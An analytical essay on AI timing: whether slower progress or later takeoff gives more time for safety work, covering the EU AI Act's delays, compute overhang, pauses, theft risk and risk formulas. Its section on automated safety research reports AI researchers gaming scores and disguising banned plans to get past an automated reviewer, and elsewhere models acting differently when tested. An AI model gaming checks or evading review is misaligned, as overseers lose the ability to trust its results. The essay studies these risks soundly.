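The economist Robin Hanson thinks it can be a mistake to start early even on a problem that will one day deserve a great deal of effort. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he gave two general reasons to wait: people will know more later, and resources they save now will have grown by the time they need them. He said the time to build a field is just before you need it. As an example, he said that people in the year 1000 who set up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction would have had no idea what they were preparing for.

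He allowed for exceptions, depending mainly on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If AI could arrive all at once and the average wait is 200 years, the chance in any one year is half a percent, which he accepted might be high enough to justify working on the problem immediately. If progress instead comes in many small steps, AI will take roughly 200 years, perhaps a tenth more or less, and people will see it coming. He thought the evidence favoured small steps. In every academic field, for example, the few most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. He also expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act.

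The AI Act's history gives his argument some support. The Commission drafted it before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the legislative process. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that early regulation can lock in categories that soon stop making sense. For instance, a law that treats all of insurance or hiring as high-risk covers both automated decisions about people and software that only reads scanned forms. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, takes their essay to imply that safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature now because they would solve the wrong problems.

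Most of the disagreement with Hanson is about dates. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. His rule was that people should start building a field roughly as long before they need it as it takes to build. The safety field took three years to almost triple in size, and the AI Act's hiring rules will have taken more than six and a half years. By Hanson's rule, anyone who expects powerful AI in the early 2030s should already be working on both.

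His point about saving resources also applies better to money than to people. A donor can invest a grant and spend more later, but a researcher who spends this year on something else does not gain extra working time later. If experienced researchers are scarce, a donor who waits may find nobody to hire.

Waiting for concrete signs also works only if they appear early enough. The "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, did limited damage, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. People govern most technologies this way, and it works when the first failure is survivable. It doesn't work if a remedy takes six years and the first clear sign comes two years before an irreversible disaster.

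### Whether people use the time

More time could also breed complacency. People find it hard to stay worried about a danger that seems decades away, and officials have more urgent things to do. Much of the evidence for this is indirect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) speculates that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to the same wish. This is a guess about readers' motives, but it describes one way a belief in slow progress could weaken preparation.

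Hanson worried that if many people sound the alarm long before the problem is acute, the public will learn to treat such warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they matter. Both this and complacency are plausible risks, but keeping the danger in the news to prevent complacency conflicts with saving the loudest warnings for later to avoid false alarms. Preparing quietly can reduce this conflict, since writing a standard or training inspectors does not require a frightened public.

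Fast progress doesn't reliably keep people alert either, because they can get used to rapid change. Bengio and colleagues describe how abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier quickly became footnotes in product updates. They think this makes it harder to judge how fast AI is advancing.

There is better evidence that institutions fail to use time even when nobody disputes the need. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also complain that the federal government had taken no concrete action on AI measures that people on both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame weak institutions more than complacency. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies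 to work together and many other bodies to act, and in the United States too many of them can block a decision. Slower AI progress would not fix that, but it might still help if governments reform themselves during the extra years.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is an example of how people use a delay. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) concludes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus, the law that postponed the duties, barely addressed this problem. Someone who wants stricter rules could make a similar complaint, because the postponed duties are no stronger than before.

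Delaying the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 also gives companies another 16 months to release products that may never have to comply. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly, although stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities.

But some of the extra time has been put to use. Germany has now created its enforcement system, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), with the Federal Network Agency in charge overall and the financial regulator BaFin responsible for AI in financial services. Legislators also chose fixed new dates instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards. That puts pressure on companies to prepare, though companies that have seen one fixed date move may doubt the next. It is too early to tell whether the delay will improve compliance.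 The original timetable already allowed two years from the Act's entry into force, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether that was too short or officials used the time badly.

### Evidence also takes time

The knowledge legislators need also lags behind AI progress. The International AI Safety Report, which has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual, but by October its editors had published an interim update because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The January report described models that reason step by step as a recent development with uncertain implications. Nine months later, millions of people were using them every day. Over roughly the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

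Publishing reports more often shortens only part of the delay. Bengio and colleagues explain that people need time to fit AI into their work, that its effects on productivity take time to appear, and that researchers then need more time to collect and analyse the data. By the time researchers know how one generation of models has affected an economy or a profession, companies may have released two more.

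Evidence about danger can be just as slow to arrive. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out a risk involving chemical, biological or similar weapons, though none of them could prove that its models posed one. Some models had also learned to recognise when they were being tested and to behave differently, which makes a reassuring test result harder to trust.

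Slower AI progress would help preparation more than it would help most other areas, because researchers could finish studying one generation of models before the next replaced it. Laws would also be less likely to be out of date when they took effect. These benefits come from the slower rate of progress, so a later arrival date for advanced AI would help much less if abilities stood still for years and then improved all at once, because researchers would have spent the wait studying the wrong systems.

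### When a slower pace helps

The timing can be put in a simple inequality. Let *T* be the time until powerful AI arrives, *L* the lead time of a protective measure, and *D* the time that passes before anyone starts on it. The measure is ready if:

D + L ≤ T

Suppose *L* is six years and seven months, as it was for the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit. If powerful AI is five years away, the measure will be late even if legislators start today. If it is eight years away, they can finish in time, but only if they start within 17 months. If the longer timeline persuades them to wait two years before starting, they will still finish too late. Slower progress improves the chances of being ready only if *D* and *L* together grow by less than *T* does. *L* can grow, as it did when the Omnibus added 16 months to it.

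The measure also has to address the danger that arrives. Hanson is right to count one advantage of starting later, which is that legislators know more about what they are regulating. This matters a lot for rules that depend on how AI systems work, but little for measures that would be useful whatever form AI takes. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make biological attacks harder with or without AI, and protecting whistleblowers would help under almost any forecast. Governments can start on such measures without first settling when powerful AI will arrive.

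## Does it matter when the extra time comes?

A year gained before near-human AI systems exist (an early year) allows different work from a year gained once people can study and use them (a late year). Legislatures can write laws in either kind of year, but researchers can't study how a near-human system behaves until one exists. Delaying near-human AI from 2030 to 2031 adds an early year, while stretching the takeoff from one year to two adds a late year.

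### Why a late year may be worth more

Researchers learn most about a system by working with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) reports that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Safety work done later is also less affected by the nearsightedness about distant dangers that Ord described.

More people would also be working on the problem. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord grant that work done in sequence has some advantages, but think the amount of good work people would do during a slow takeoff probably outweighs them. A slower takeoff also lets people do more of that extra work in sequence.

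Much early work may turn out not to matter. Forethought considers the objection that most preparation can wait for superintelligence. In its medical example, someone who looks for new drugs today makes a difference only until drug-discovery AI arrives and finds far more. Alignment is an exception under this objection, because people can't safely leave their other problems to a misaligned superintelligence.

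Governments may also find it easier to agree on a slowdown once they can see what they are slowing down. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. He discusses this in Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), whose tagline is that if we pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake." Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, would welcome a slowdown that gave the world a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before it had to deal with the technology of 2200.

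Bostrom (2026) favors extra time that comes late most strongly. For many settings of his models, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reaches this result by counting only the interests of people now alive, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### What the early years are for

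Extra time that comes late, when AI is close to human level, is most useful to people who have already prepared for it. A government that wants to inspect a near-human system needs trained inspectors with legal powers. If putting those in place takes as long as the EU's AI Act did, and the takeoff lasts only a year or two, the government has to start long before the takeoff. Theoretical research that needs a decade of successive steps has to start equally early.

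Late years are also more dangerous, because the systems under study can already do harm. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurement. In the model, ability rises slowly at first and then very fast, so the second half of the increase takes only the last three months. Gan assigns that half three-quarters of the total hazard.

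In this model, hazard comes both from having a system of a given ability in use and from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both at every later stage, and a year's worth cuts later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. A pause in development stops the hazard from training but not the hazard from systems already in use.

Gan's equations can therefore be used to compare a one-year pause at two different points, with computing power held fixed during the pause. A pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. A pause halfway through the takeoff, 15 months in, lowers it only to 67%, because the world has already faced a quarter of the hazard it would have faced without a pause, and the system in use during the pause is much more dangerous.

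This result assumes that researchers learn at the same rate however capable the systems are. Supporters of late time would reject that assumption. If researchers learned about four times as fast during the halfway pause, that pause would do as much good as the one at the start. A laboratory could also make a late pause less dangerous by locking the system away instead of continuing to sell access to it. So late time is better if near-human systems make safety research several times more productive and people can keep those systems contained. Otherwise, pausing sooner may be better.

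### The two-by-two

Since arrival can be early or late, and takeoff slow or fast, there are four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | Few years to prepare, then years to study near-human systems | Few years to prepare, and only months or less to study them |
| **Late arrival** | Many years to prepare, then years to study near-human systems | Many years to prepare, but only months or less to study them |

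If they could choose, people who want more time would pick late arrival with a slow takeoff, which gives the most time both before AI arrives and during the takeoff. Early arrival with a fast takeoff gives the least. It is harder to choose between early arrival with a slow takeoff and late arrival with a fast one, and that choice matters if early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely.

OpenAI argued in 2023 that the timing matters. According to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang. The smaller overhang would slow the takeoff, giving people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. The company also expected that AGI developers would probably need to agree to slow down at critical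 moments.

The plan relied on companies keeping that promise after years of competition. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared it to an oil company promising to do whatever environmentalists want, but only once climate change becomes a real threat.

OpenAI's position has since become less definite. In a later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, the company leaves open whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches the ability to improve itself, and hopes that safety research will help answer that question.

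### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that already exists and that developers could suddenly put to a new use. If governments banned large training runs for several years but let factories go on making chips, the chips would pile up in data centres, where they would serve customers and run small experiments. When the ban ended, developers could put them all into one training run many times larger than the last, and then use them to run many copies of the result. AI ability would jump, and researchers would never get to study the intermediate models that companies would otherwise have built. The same thing could happen without a ban if the field lacked some important idea for years while chips became cheaper.

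Someone might see speed as a safety measure because, if developers build AGI while chips are still scarce, there is no stockpile to drive a sudden takeoff. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also says that a hardware overhang could increase the risk from AI, as could war.

Gan's equations also give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In them, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If developers pause for two years at the start of the takeoff while chips keep accumulating, they resume with 16 times the computing power and work four times as fast. The rest of the takeoff then lasts about six and a half months instead of 18. The pause therefore adds 24 months at the start and removes eleven and a half months from the rest. Judged only by the time it gives researchers, the pause does harm if a month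 later in the takeoff is worth more than about twice as much as a month at the start.

The growth of computing power is one of two developments since 2023 that have weakened OpenAI's version of the argument. Rapid progress was supposed to use up the spare chips, but it has also attracted the money to make many more, so chips would not be scarce if AGI arrived soon. In October 2026 Anthropic arranged a $63 billion debt deal for AI chips, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192*.

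The other is AI research automation, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In Patel's podcast, Erdil describes a feedback loop where AI systems find ways to get more research out of a fixed pool of chips, which leads to better systems, and perhaps to ten years of progress in six months. If that happens, the takeoff will be fast whether or not there is an overhang, and hurrying to AGI will have reduced the time before AGI without adding any afterwards.

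Erdil puts the chance of such a loop within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes the question more urgent, but automation is still incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and that researchers gave them very little high-level planning to do.

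If Erdil is right and chips remain a bottleneck, an overhang is a weaker reason to hurry but still a good reason to design a slowdown carefully. Limiting training without limiting chip production would let a stockpile of chips build up, which a limit on chips would avoid.

### Safety research done by AI

If AI can automate capability research, it may be able to automate safety research too. If it made both ten times as fast, a one-month takeoff would contain ten months' worth of each, and a short takeoff would be much less alarming than it sounds. This is Bostrom's universal accelerator again, except that parliaments, courts and anything else that has to move at human speed would not speed up.

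The speed-up also depends on how companies divide their computing power. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety. Quadrupling the safety share to 20% makes safety learning only 1.5 times as fast, because half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns.

There is now some evidence about how well AI does this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Two of the three authors work with Anthropic. The ten were:

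- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting harmful help
- obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score. Each could also see what the others had tried. The score measured how far the method had moved the model from its original behaviour towards perfect behaviour, averaged over several tests. The experimenters threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general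 knowledge or following instructions.

The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their top-scoring method also improved the model on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same tests. The participants submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An hour of the automated researcher's time cost about $4, compared with $150 for a person's.

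The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. The result shows that AI can cheaply try many plausible fixes, which is useful, but not that AI is the better alignment researcher.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Many hopes for the takeoff depend on repeating this step, with each generation of AI helping to align the next.

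People already knew about all ten failures and could measure them. When a kind of failure is new, an automated researcher has nothing to score itself against. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, AI would speed up both kinds of research and still leave safety further behind.

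### Trusting the automated researchers

It is also hard to know when to believe the results. Chen and colleagues found the AI cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly it resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by luck, but in eight cases it tried to get a banned plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it. No cheating attempt became a reported method, though these systems were not trying very hard to avoid detection. According to Christiano and Wiblin, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

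Fixed tests made the cheating fairly easy to catch. But much of the research that matters for superintelligence has no such test, so people would have to judge the work by reading it. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that human reviewers could miss errors in this kind of research. A misaligned system could also deliberately produce a flawed alignment method that looks sound, and people would then be relying on the system's honesty when that is what they need to check.

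One way to reduce this problem is to give AI work that people can check without trusting whoever did it, and mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Reed describes an organisation called Resolution that plans to combine mathematicians and other scientists with extensive AI automation. Models can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs, so theory may be unusually easy to automate. That would matter a lot to people who think, as Soares does, that theory is the part of alignment that has to be done one step after another, because AI could speed up each step as well as add more workers. But a correct proof about a simplified model may not apply to the system a company has built.

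Current plans lean heavily on automated safety research, whatever its weaknesses. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the takeoff. In that case, the takeoff will need to last long enough for people to check what the AI systems find.

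### Whether anyone could stop at the right moment

Christiano, who puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, doubts that laboratories could slow down when they needed to. Suppose a laboratory builds a very powerful system and delays its release after seeing signs that it is going wrong. Because the laboratory's security is weak, there is a good chance that someone will steal the system or the techniques for building it. The laboratory can then no longer safely wait, because it is in a close race with the thief, who may deploy the same dangerous system first. Christiano therefore wants laboratories to stop making further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.

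If he is right, a plan to hurry now and slow down later will fail unless several years of security work come first. Holden Karnofsky similarly wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that information security was not good enough and would not be quick to fix. He added that a stolen model could become more dangerous later, as people found ways to improve it without retraining it.

Recent incidents support the concern about security, though they don't show that anyone has stolen a leading model. Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through weaknesses in outside suppliers' software. He also notes in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device.

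Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that theft could matter a great deal during a pause, but he thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts, even if the top American laboratories paused for a substantial period. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because most of the rival's progress has come from the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If that is right, a leader might be able to pause for a few months without rivals catching up, unless they steal its work.

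A longer pause would need an agreement between the rivals, which becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. If either country cheats, the other needs time to find out and respond. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years, because both countries have more chips. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, monitoring is worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months. Doing verified safety research together extends that to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

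Some proposals try to secure extra time in the late period by law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles for legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people). Such a limit would have to be in force before AI reached that point.

### The same five years, split two ways

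Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is five years away. Near-human AI could arrive after four years, leaving one year to work with it, or after one year, leaving four. Suppose also that researchers do one unit of safety work in each year before near-human AI arrives and, as a starting assumption, three units in each year after, with its help.

| Assumption | Four years before, one during | One year before, four during |
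|---|---|---|
| A late year is worth three early ones | 7 units | 13 units |
| A late year is worth the same as an early one | 5 units | 5 units |
| A late year is worth half as much, because emergencies take up people's time | 4.5 units | 3 units |
| A late year is worth three, but theft ends the late period after six months if laboratories are not secure | 7 units | 2.5 units |

Researchers can finish a four-year serial project in time either way if it doesn't need near-human systems, because they can continue it during the takeoff. The split matters to serial work only if people must finish it before near-human AI arrives, as with security. If the security work takes three years, the laboratories in the first case finish with a year to spare. In the second case they spend two years holding near-human systems that they can't protect, and a theft in the first six months produces the result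 in the last row.

Which split is better depends on how much safety work is needed. If five units are enough, four years before and one during will do, and there is no reason to risk a theft. If ten units are needed, only the split with four late years can succeed, and only if nobody steals the systems first. Three years before and two during gives nine units with no unprotected period, two more than four years before and one during. In this example, early years are worth more than late ones until the laboratories are secure, and less after that.

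## Can slower progress make the world less safe?

Slower progress can also add danger. Someone could start a nuclear war or release an engineered virus while the world waits for AI that might have helped prevent it. More companies and governments could learn to build powerful AI, a careful developer could lose its lead, and the field could move on to a kind of AI that is harder to inspect. A delay makes the world safer only if the safety work done in the meantime outweighs these added dangers.

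### Dangers from outside AI

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's other existential threats, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. If they are right, slower AI progress would leave humanity exposed to those threats for longer.

In 2022, McAleese estimated how delaying superintelligence would affect total existential risk, which he defined as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe from AI or anything else. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He called both guesses very uncertain. In his model, delay reduces total risk if a year of research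 removes more risk from AI than other sources add in that year. With his numbers, faster progress would be safer only if other sources added more than about one percentage point of risk a year.

For the other sources he used estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

| Source of danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
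| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |

The first five are what Bostrom called state risks, which build up over time. Together they add about 0.003% of risk a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk a year of alignment research removes. McAleese concluded that humanity could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence without much state risk building up.

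He treated the last three as step risks, since they come mainly from new technologies such as synthetic biology. Together they total about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese thought that if these risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, speeding up AI progress might reduce total risk.

But comparing totals for a century makes the case for hurrying look stronger than it is. If spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, roughly a twelfth of what McAleese expects from a year of alignment research, so delay is still better by his own condition. Hurrying would make sense only if the other dangers were concentrated in a short period, for instance around the invention of a cheap way to make deadly viruses, or if alignment research had become much less productive than he assumed.

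A reviewer of the paper doubted that risk would fall by a steady one percentage point a year, since going from 50% to 49% is unlikely to take as long as going from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that a growing number of researchers, working on increasingly relevant systems, might cancel out diminishing returns. He later added a curve in which risk falls by a constant proportion each year instead.

The order in which technologies arrive could also matter. If an aligned superintelligence comes first, it can help people handle the other new technologies, but if it comes last, humanity has to survive all of those and then AI too. Bostrom cites a related growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that model, faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening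 the dangerous period, even if it adds risk in the short run. McAleese objects to the argument about order because bringing AI forward leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow the other dangerous technologies, which would also put AI first but wouldn't reduce the time for alignment research.

AI may also create some dangers before it can help with them. Forethought expects that AI may be able to disrupt a society's collective reasoning before anyone can use it to manage that disruption well. People could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence might not help against them, because they would control it. Reaching superintelligence sooner would also bring these dangers forward and leave less time to prepare for them.

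An aligned superintelligence would not necessarily make the world peaceful either. One commenter on McAleese's paper pointed out that governments whose interests conflicted with the system's would have a strong incentive to attack it, especially if it were only moderately superhuman and they thought they could win.

### The trade-off as a formula

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turned the choice of date into a short calculation. The version below simplifies his, and its numbers are invented. Let *r* be the annual outside risk, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe from anything other than AI. Let A(T) be the chance that AI causes one if it arrives in *T* years. The chance that humanity survives both is:

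S(T) = e^(−rT) × (1 − A(T))

The first factor is the chance of reaching year *T*, and the second, 1 − A, is the chance of surviving AI's arrival. Each year of waiting reduces A but adds a chance *r* of losing a future that had a 1 − A chance of turning out well. So delay helps as long as A falls by more than r(1 − A) a year.

Suppose that A, the chance of not surviving AI's arrival, starts at 30% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, so that A(T) = 0.30 × e^(−0.05T). If AI arrived today, the chance of survival would be 70%. Waiting stops being worthwhile once A has fallen to r/(r + 0.05), where r is the yearly risk from other causes.

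| Outside risk per year | Best delay | AI risk on arrival | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 55 years | 2% | 93% |
| 0.5% | About 24 years | 9% | 81% |
| 2% | About 1 year | 29% | 70% |

If the outside risk is above about 2.1% a year, no delay helps. The estimate of 8% a century in McAleese's paper is roughly 0.09% a year, so the first row roughly applies for anyone who accepts that estimate and the rest of this example.

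The model's main assumption is that the outside risk disappears if humanity survives AI's arrival. If AI only reduces that risk, the reason to hurry is weaker, and only the part AI removes should count as *r*, because the rest remains whichever date people choose. If AI halves an outside risk of 0.5%, for example, the best delay rises from 24 years to 37. If AI doesn't reduce the outside risk at all, people should wait for as long as A keeps falling.

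The model also assumes that the outside risk stays constant and that the delay doesn't affect it. A pause that caused a deep recession or a conflict between great powers would raise *r*. The formula counts only survival, so it leaves out whatever people suffer while they wait.

The long delays also depend on A continuing to fall. If safety research stalls after ten years, through complacency or lack of money, and AI risk stays at 18%, the best date in both of the first two rows is year ten, because every later year adds outside risk without reducing AI risk. With outside risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of survival falls from 78% in year ten to below the original 70% after year 31. With outside risk of 0.1%, it doesn't fall below 70% until year 156. So when outside risk is low, waiting too long does much less harm than going too soon.

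Binder noticed that better safety research could lead a government to build an AI system too soon. A government faces a higher annual outside risk, *r*, than humanity does, because it could be destroyed in a war that humanity would survive. Suppose that AI risk falls by 10% a year. If humanity's outside risk is 0.1% a year, it should wait until AI risk is down to about 1%. But a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed would go ahead once AI risk fell to about 9%. If a new safety method then cut AI risk from 12% to 5%, the government would build its system immediately, when it would otherwise have waited. Humanity would face a 5% risk that it could have reduced much further by waiting.

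### More developers and lost leads

The date depends in practice on whoever is able to build the system, though the formula treats it as a choice humanity makes together, and delay can increase the number of able developers. McAleese expects that only a few rich companies or states will be able to afford a superintelligence at first, and that more will be able to as computing gets cheaper. A compute overhang would therefore let in smaller developers as well as cause a sudden jump in ability. These developers might have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to find. Having more developers would also make a race more likely and an agreement harder to reach. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence.

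The number of developers matters because a single reckless one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each had an independent 5% chance of going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. McAleese made a similar point in reply to a commenter who wanted to stop funding AI until humanity had dealt with nuclear weapons. People disagree about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so a ban fails if even one capable developer is optimistic enough to carry on.

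Large companies could respond by spending heavily on chips, so that one of them reaches superintelligence before the small developers can afford it, but that would leave less time for alignment. McAleese prefers to slow hardware progress, which keeps the number of developers small and gives researchers more time, though he expects chip makers to resist. He thinks it would be more feasible for cloud providers to deny large amounts of computing power to customers who don't show a strong commitment to safety.

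A company that pauses alone can also lose its lead. Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well. But the pause would be short. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. Even if rivals took twice as long to close the gap as its size suggests, as they do at first in Gan's model, the pause would be far shorter than the decades in the table above. If the new leader is just as careful, humanity has gained a few months of safety work and lost little, but if it is much less careful, the pause may have made things worse.

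Governments can impose longer pauses, but these can go wrong in more ways. Bostrom worries that a national ban would push AI development underground or into less cooperative countries. If the ban exempted national security, the work might move to the military, where he expects less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people less willing to pause again when it mattered.

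An international ban with inspections would prevent some of this, but no country could continue the research, so the ban might never end. Enforcing it might also require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

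Most of these dangers come from deliberate attempts to slow AI. If progress is slow because the research is hard, there is no ban to evade and no reason for the work to move to the military. Rivals may still close the gap, since copying a discovery is usually easier than making one. But evidence that deliberate pauses would backfire doesn't show that a naturally slower pace would be dangerous.

### A different kind of AI

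Many of today's leading models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People can read and check this text, though it isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. If AI takes decades longer to arrive, developers may have replaced these models with a design that reasons entirely in a form nobody can read. Safety researchers would then lose an important source of evidence and, as Paleka warned, their methods for reading the insides of models might fail too.

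This is speculation about designs that nobody has built, but there is a way to model the loss of old knowledge. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable. If ability rises by ΔF, the fraction of earlier knowledge that is still useful is:

e^(−dΔF)

Here a higher *d* means that less of the knowledge carries over as AI advances. If *d* is ln 2, half of the knowledge is still useful after one unit of progress, and a quarter after two. The loss depends on how far AI has advanced, not how many years have passed. Slow progress therefore loses more knowledge than fast progress only if the extra years lead to a different design, for which much less of the old knowledge is useful.

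In the earlier example, suppose developers change to a new design after 15 years and only half of the safety work done so far applies to it. AI risk jumps from 14% to 21%, and it takes another seven and a half years of research to bring it back down. If the outside risk is 0.1% a year, it is still worth waiting, because the chance of survival is 85% just before the change but reaches 92% if people then wait long enough. If the outside risk is 0.5% a year, the chance of survival is 80% just before the change and never gets above 78% afterwards, so it would be better to build AI while the old design is still in use.

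The new design might instead be easier to inspect. With more time, researchers could look for systems whose workings people can follow, and governments could require developers to use them. Fast progress could also lead to a new design. If AI systems take over AI research, they might replace today's design within months, before people have learned to inspect the new one.

### Counting only people alive today

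So far the aim has been to maximise humanity's chance of survival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks which date would be best for people alive now, and mostly finds that much shorter delays would be better for them. About 170,000 people die every day. An aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people could die because of each day of delay even if no catastrophe happens. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

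He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would face the same low death rate as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

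This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

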